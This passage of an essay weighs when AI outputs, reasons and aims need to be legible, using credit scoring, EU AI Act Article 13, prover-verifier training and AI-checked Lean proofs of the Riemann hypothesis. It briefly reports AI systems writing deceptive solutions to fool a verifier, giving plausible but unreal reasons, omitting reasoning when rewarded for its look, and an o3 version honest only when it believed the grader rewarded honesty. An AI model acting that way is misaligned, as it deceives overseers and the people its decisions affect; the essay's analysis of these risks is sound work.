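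The lender's engineers need the same information. If they know only that the system makes too many mistakes, they can retrain it and hope it improves, but they won't know to correct the records when it is confusing people who share a name.

The loan officer who signs the refusal also has to take responsibility for it, and people who take responsibility for a decision are usually expected to give reasons for it. An officer who can say only that the computer printed 550 can't do that. Legal liability doesn't require such understanding, since an airline can be liable for an engine fault that none of its staff could have explained.

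### Reliable results without reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often use treatments they can't explain, and are right to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure how it works. Medical theories have also supplied convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when our causal knowledge is this shaky, we shouldn't give up accuracy to get a system we can explain. He thinks regulators should instead insist on careful tests of how well a system does a particular job.

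In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues later described how one of these systems learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home might have killed some asthmatic patients. The researchers noticed the problem because this system used readable rules. They worried that a more accurate neural network had learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

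London can reply that nobody had tested the system for deciding whom to send home. This is a good reply, but it requires people to know at least what the output means. "Low risk with the usual treatment" and "low risk if sent home" are different predictions, so testing the system on one does not show that it is accurate on the other.

The argument is weaker for lending than for medicine. A trial shows whether the patients who took a drug recovered, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as an experiment. Lucie may also object to being judged on certain grounds, such as her sex, even if they predict defaults accurately, while a patient who wants the right diagnosis seldom has such an objection.

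### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires legibility from systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems for scoring people's credit. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which includes changes made up to July 2026, requires the operation of these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions covering their intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks.

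The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must design it this way. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, in this case the lender. A lender that builds its own system is both provider and deployer. Article 13 is therefore meant to help the lender, rather than Lucie, interpret her score. Lucie's own rights come from other sources, including data protection law and Article 86 of the Act, under which people affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role.

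As of December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply. An online copy of *Article 13* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 13 doesn't define "interpret" or specify how much transparency is enough. Suppose the provider tells the lender that about 12 in every 100 applicants who score 550 will default. The lender then knows what the number means but not why Lucie got it. Whether the provider has done enough depends on whether interpreting an output includes knowing the reasons for it. The instructions must describe features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that a system could lawfully lack them. But the Article also requires transparency about how the system operates, and the lender can't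 learn that from the meaning of a score.

The provider must state the system's intended purpose, but this describes what the provider wants, and training may have produced something else.

### What legibility costs

DeepSeek tested how rewarding a model for reasoning in one language affects its performance. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained mainly by rewarding correct answers, and its reasoning came to mix languages such as English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the proportion of the reasoning that was in the intended language. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without this reward. The reward kept the smaller model's reasoning in one language, whereas without it the reasoning mixed languages more as training went on. Scores with the reward were about the same in mathematics and slightly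 lower in coding.

The reward had little drawback, but it only required text to stay in one language, and such text can still make no sense. Google's accidental experiment suggests that rewarding reasoning for how it looks can also teach a model to leave things out.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. The prover's task was sometimes to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and sometimes to write wrong ones that would fool it. The verifier gradually learned to spot the deceptive solutions, and the prover learned to write correct solutions that were easy to tell apart from them.

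People working under a time limit also became better at judging the honest solutions, though the training had used only the small verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before that training. But training for solutions that are easy to check improved the model's accuracy only about half as much, a shortfall that the researchers called a legibility tax.

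*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the legibility tax, the loss of accuracy that can come from training a model to produce solutions that are easy to check. One model is trained only to get the right answer, and a second is trained to rewrite the first one's solutions so that a weak verifier can check them. Accuracy need not fall, because the second model has to keep the first one's answer.

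The rewritten argument may not reflect how the first model reached its answer. This hardly matters in mathematics, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. But in Lucie's case, a second model could write plausible grounds for refusing her, and she could waste months disputing them even though they had played no part in the decision.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

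Kirchner's small verifier could be fooled, but mathematicians have a much stricter way to check a proof that nobody understands. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The person running the check doesn't have to know what the proof is about.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and has many consequences for prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed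 that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several separately written programs had checked the steps.

At that point, people were certain the theorem was true but could not explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and meant to prove a more general form of the same hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that several readers used AI models to find problems in the draft within about eight hours. The proof Alpöge announced was therefore the one mathematicians could rely on, even though Masullo's was the only one they could read.

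In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks Alpöge's proof and two other AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The other two show that speeds in equations for fluid flow can become infinite even with no outside force. The table adds Masullo's draft for comparison.

| Result | Do mathematicians understand the theorem? | Has a computer checked a proof? | Can people follow the proof? |
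|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations (fluids without friction) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a written paper |
| Navier–Stokes equations (fluids with friction) | Yes | Yes | The strategy is clear, but the paper needs more work |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Riemann hypothesis, Masullo | Yes | No | It is written for people, but readers have reported problems |

### Knowing what the computer checked

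A computer can confirm a proof without anyone understanding it, but someone still has to understand the theorem. Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that appear to state the theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

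A Lean expert would notice this mistake at once, but other statements are much harder to read. One company's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, but the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is the proof itself, since a botched definition would probably have made the theorem false. His reasoning resembles the principle of charity and has a similar weakness, because a mistake in a definition could also have made the theorem easier to prove.

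Readers can also misunderstand what a successful check covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did, but someone who saw it alongside the paper might easily assume that it did.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that it takes human judgment to recognise whether a formal statement means what people intend. The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case, because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of it before there was a proof to check.

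### Proofs that come with explanations

The proof a computer checks can also differ from the one the explanation describes. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes giving a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the successful check to mean that the original argument was valid would have been misled.

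They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof of September 2026, which showed that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed under an outside force. One step in the written proof is meant to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has confirmed the theorem but not the explanation that people would read, though they don't say that the written proof is wrong.

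They also argue that, because mathematical prose is ambiguous, no computer program can always translate it faithfully. People can still compare one paper with its code, as they did themselves.

### What understanding adds

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one a machine could check. An intelligible proof shows people what makes the theorem true, in ideas they can discuss and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI's September proof gives an answer but may not yet be a solution, since a solution must also be intelligible.

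*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) takes the more extreme view that a verified but unreadable proof conveys only one bit of information, namely that the computer accepted it. This undervalues the bit, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of it would remove that assumption even if nobody ever understood the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its reliability, which a checked proof provides.

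An unreadable proof doesn't help people with the next problem. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that after a proof is generated and verified, someone still has to explain it, other mathematicians have to absorb it, and eventually the result should enter the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) questions whether a community even knows a result that none of its members has read. If an AI produced a verified but unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it seems natural to say that mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true, much as they know the result of a reliable measurement, but wouldn't know why.

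There is also some reason to expect that mathematicians will come to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that within five days, researchers at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten its 17 million lines as about 76,000. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had made the proof long partly as a joke and thought most of it was probably unnecessary. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have come from padding rather than alien ideas.

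A proof still needs explaining after the padding is removed. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that explaining formal proofs will be harder for machines than writing them, because an explanation has to suit its audience. Tao warns that a text can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, from which the reader can tell where to slow down.

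A conversation may explain a proof better than a text. Tao (2026) describes learning some of the key ideas of an earlier AI-assisted proof about fluids in a phone call with Tristan Buckmaster, one of its authors. Buckmaster could explain them because he understood the proof. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, fears that machines will soon produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that pass a proof checker, not proofs that people can understand. That hasn't happened yet, but nothing in such training would prevent it.

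### Conclusions, reasons and aims

The case for requiring legible conclusions is the strongest. Even London's argument depends on legible conclusions, because nobody can test whether a system is reliable without knowing what its outputs mean. Similarly, a checked proof is of little use to people who have misread the theorem. The requirement is also fairly undemanding, since a system can still reach its conclusions by any method. Outputs that only other machines use might be an exception, though someone would still need to know what the machines as a whole are for.

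Requiring legible reasons makes most sense when there is no independent way to check a conclusion. Nobody can prove in Lean that Lucie is high risk, and if the lender refuses her, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid. Her best chance of exposing a mistake is to see what the decision was based on. Some grounds are unacceptable even when they are accurate, and people can't object to grounds they don't know about. But the stated reasons must be the real ones, which readable text doesn't guarantee. If a law required only an explanation, a system that had learned to write what readers like might satisfy it without giving its real reasons.

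When an AI's output can be reliably checked, the argument for requiring legible reasons is that people can learn from them. A journal could reasonably accept that a theorem is true and still refuse to publish the proof until someone had explained it, but it would be a mistake to suppress the result in the meantime. The same goes for a drug that works in trials, or a gravitational wave detector that physicists could build and test before they had worked out how it detects so much.

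Legible aims matter most for systems that act over long periods with little supervision. People can't inspect everything such a system does, and they need to know what it will do in situations nobody has tested. A good record isn't enough to predict this. For example, the late version of o3 usually kept its promises only when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. London's argument provides little reassurance here, because the system's performance depends on something an ordinary trial would hold fixed.

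Rules about aims are hard to write because nobody can yet read aims directly from a network, and the same behaviour can fit several. A regulator could require developers to name the most likely alternatives to the aim they intended, and to report tests in which those alternatives would lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind. Regulators would learn more from these reports than from a statement of intended purpose, though some possibilities would remain open.

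Mathematicians could accept Claude's proof without knowing what Claude was aiming at, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author wanted. To keep any malicious code in the original from interfering, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an inert copy of the proof. An agent that manages a company's accounts can't be made inert and still do its job, so its owners have more reason to ask about its aims.
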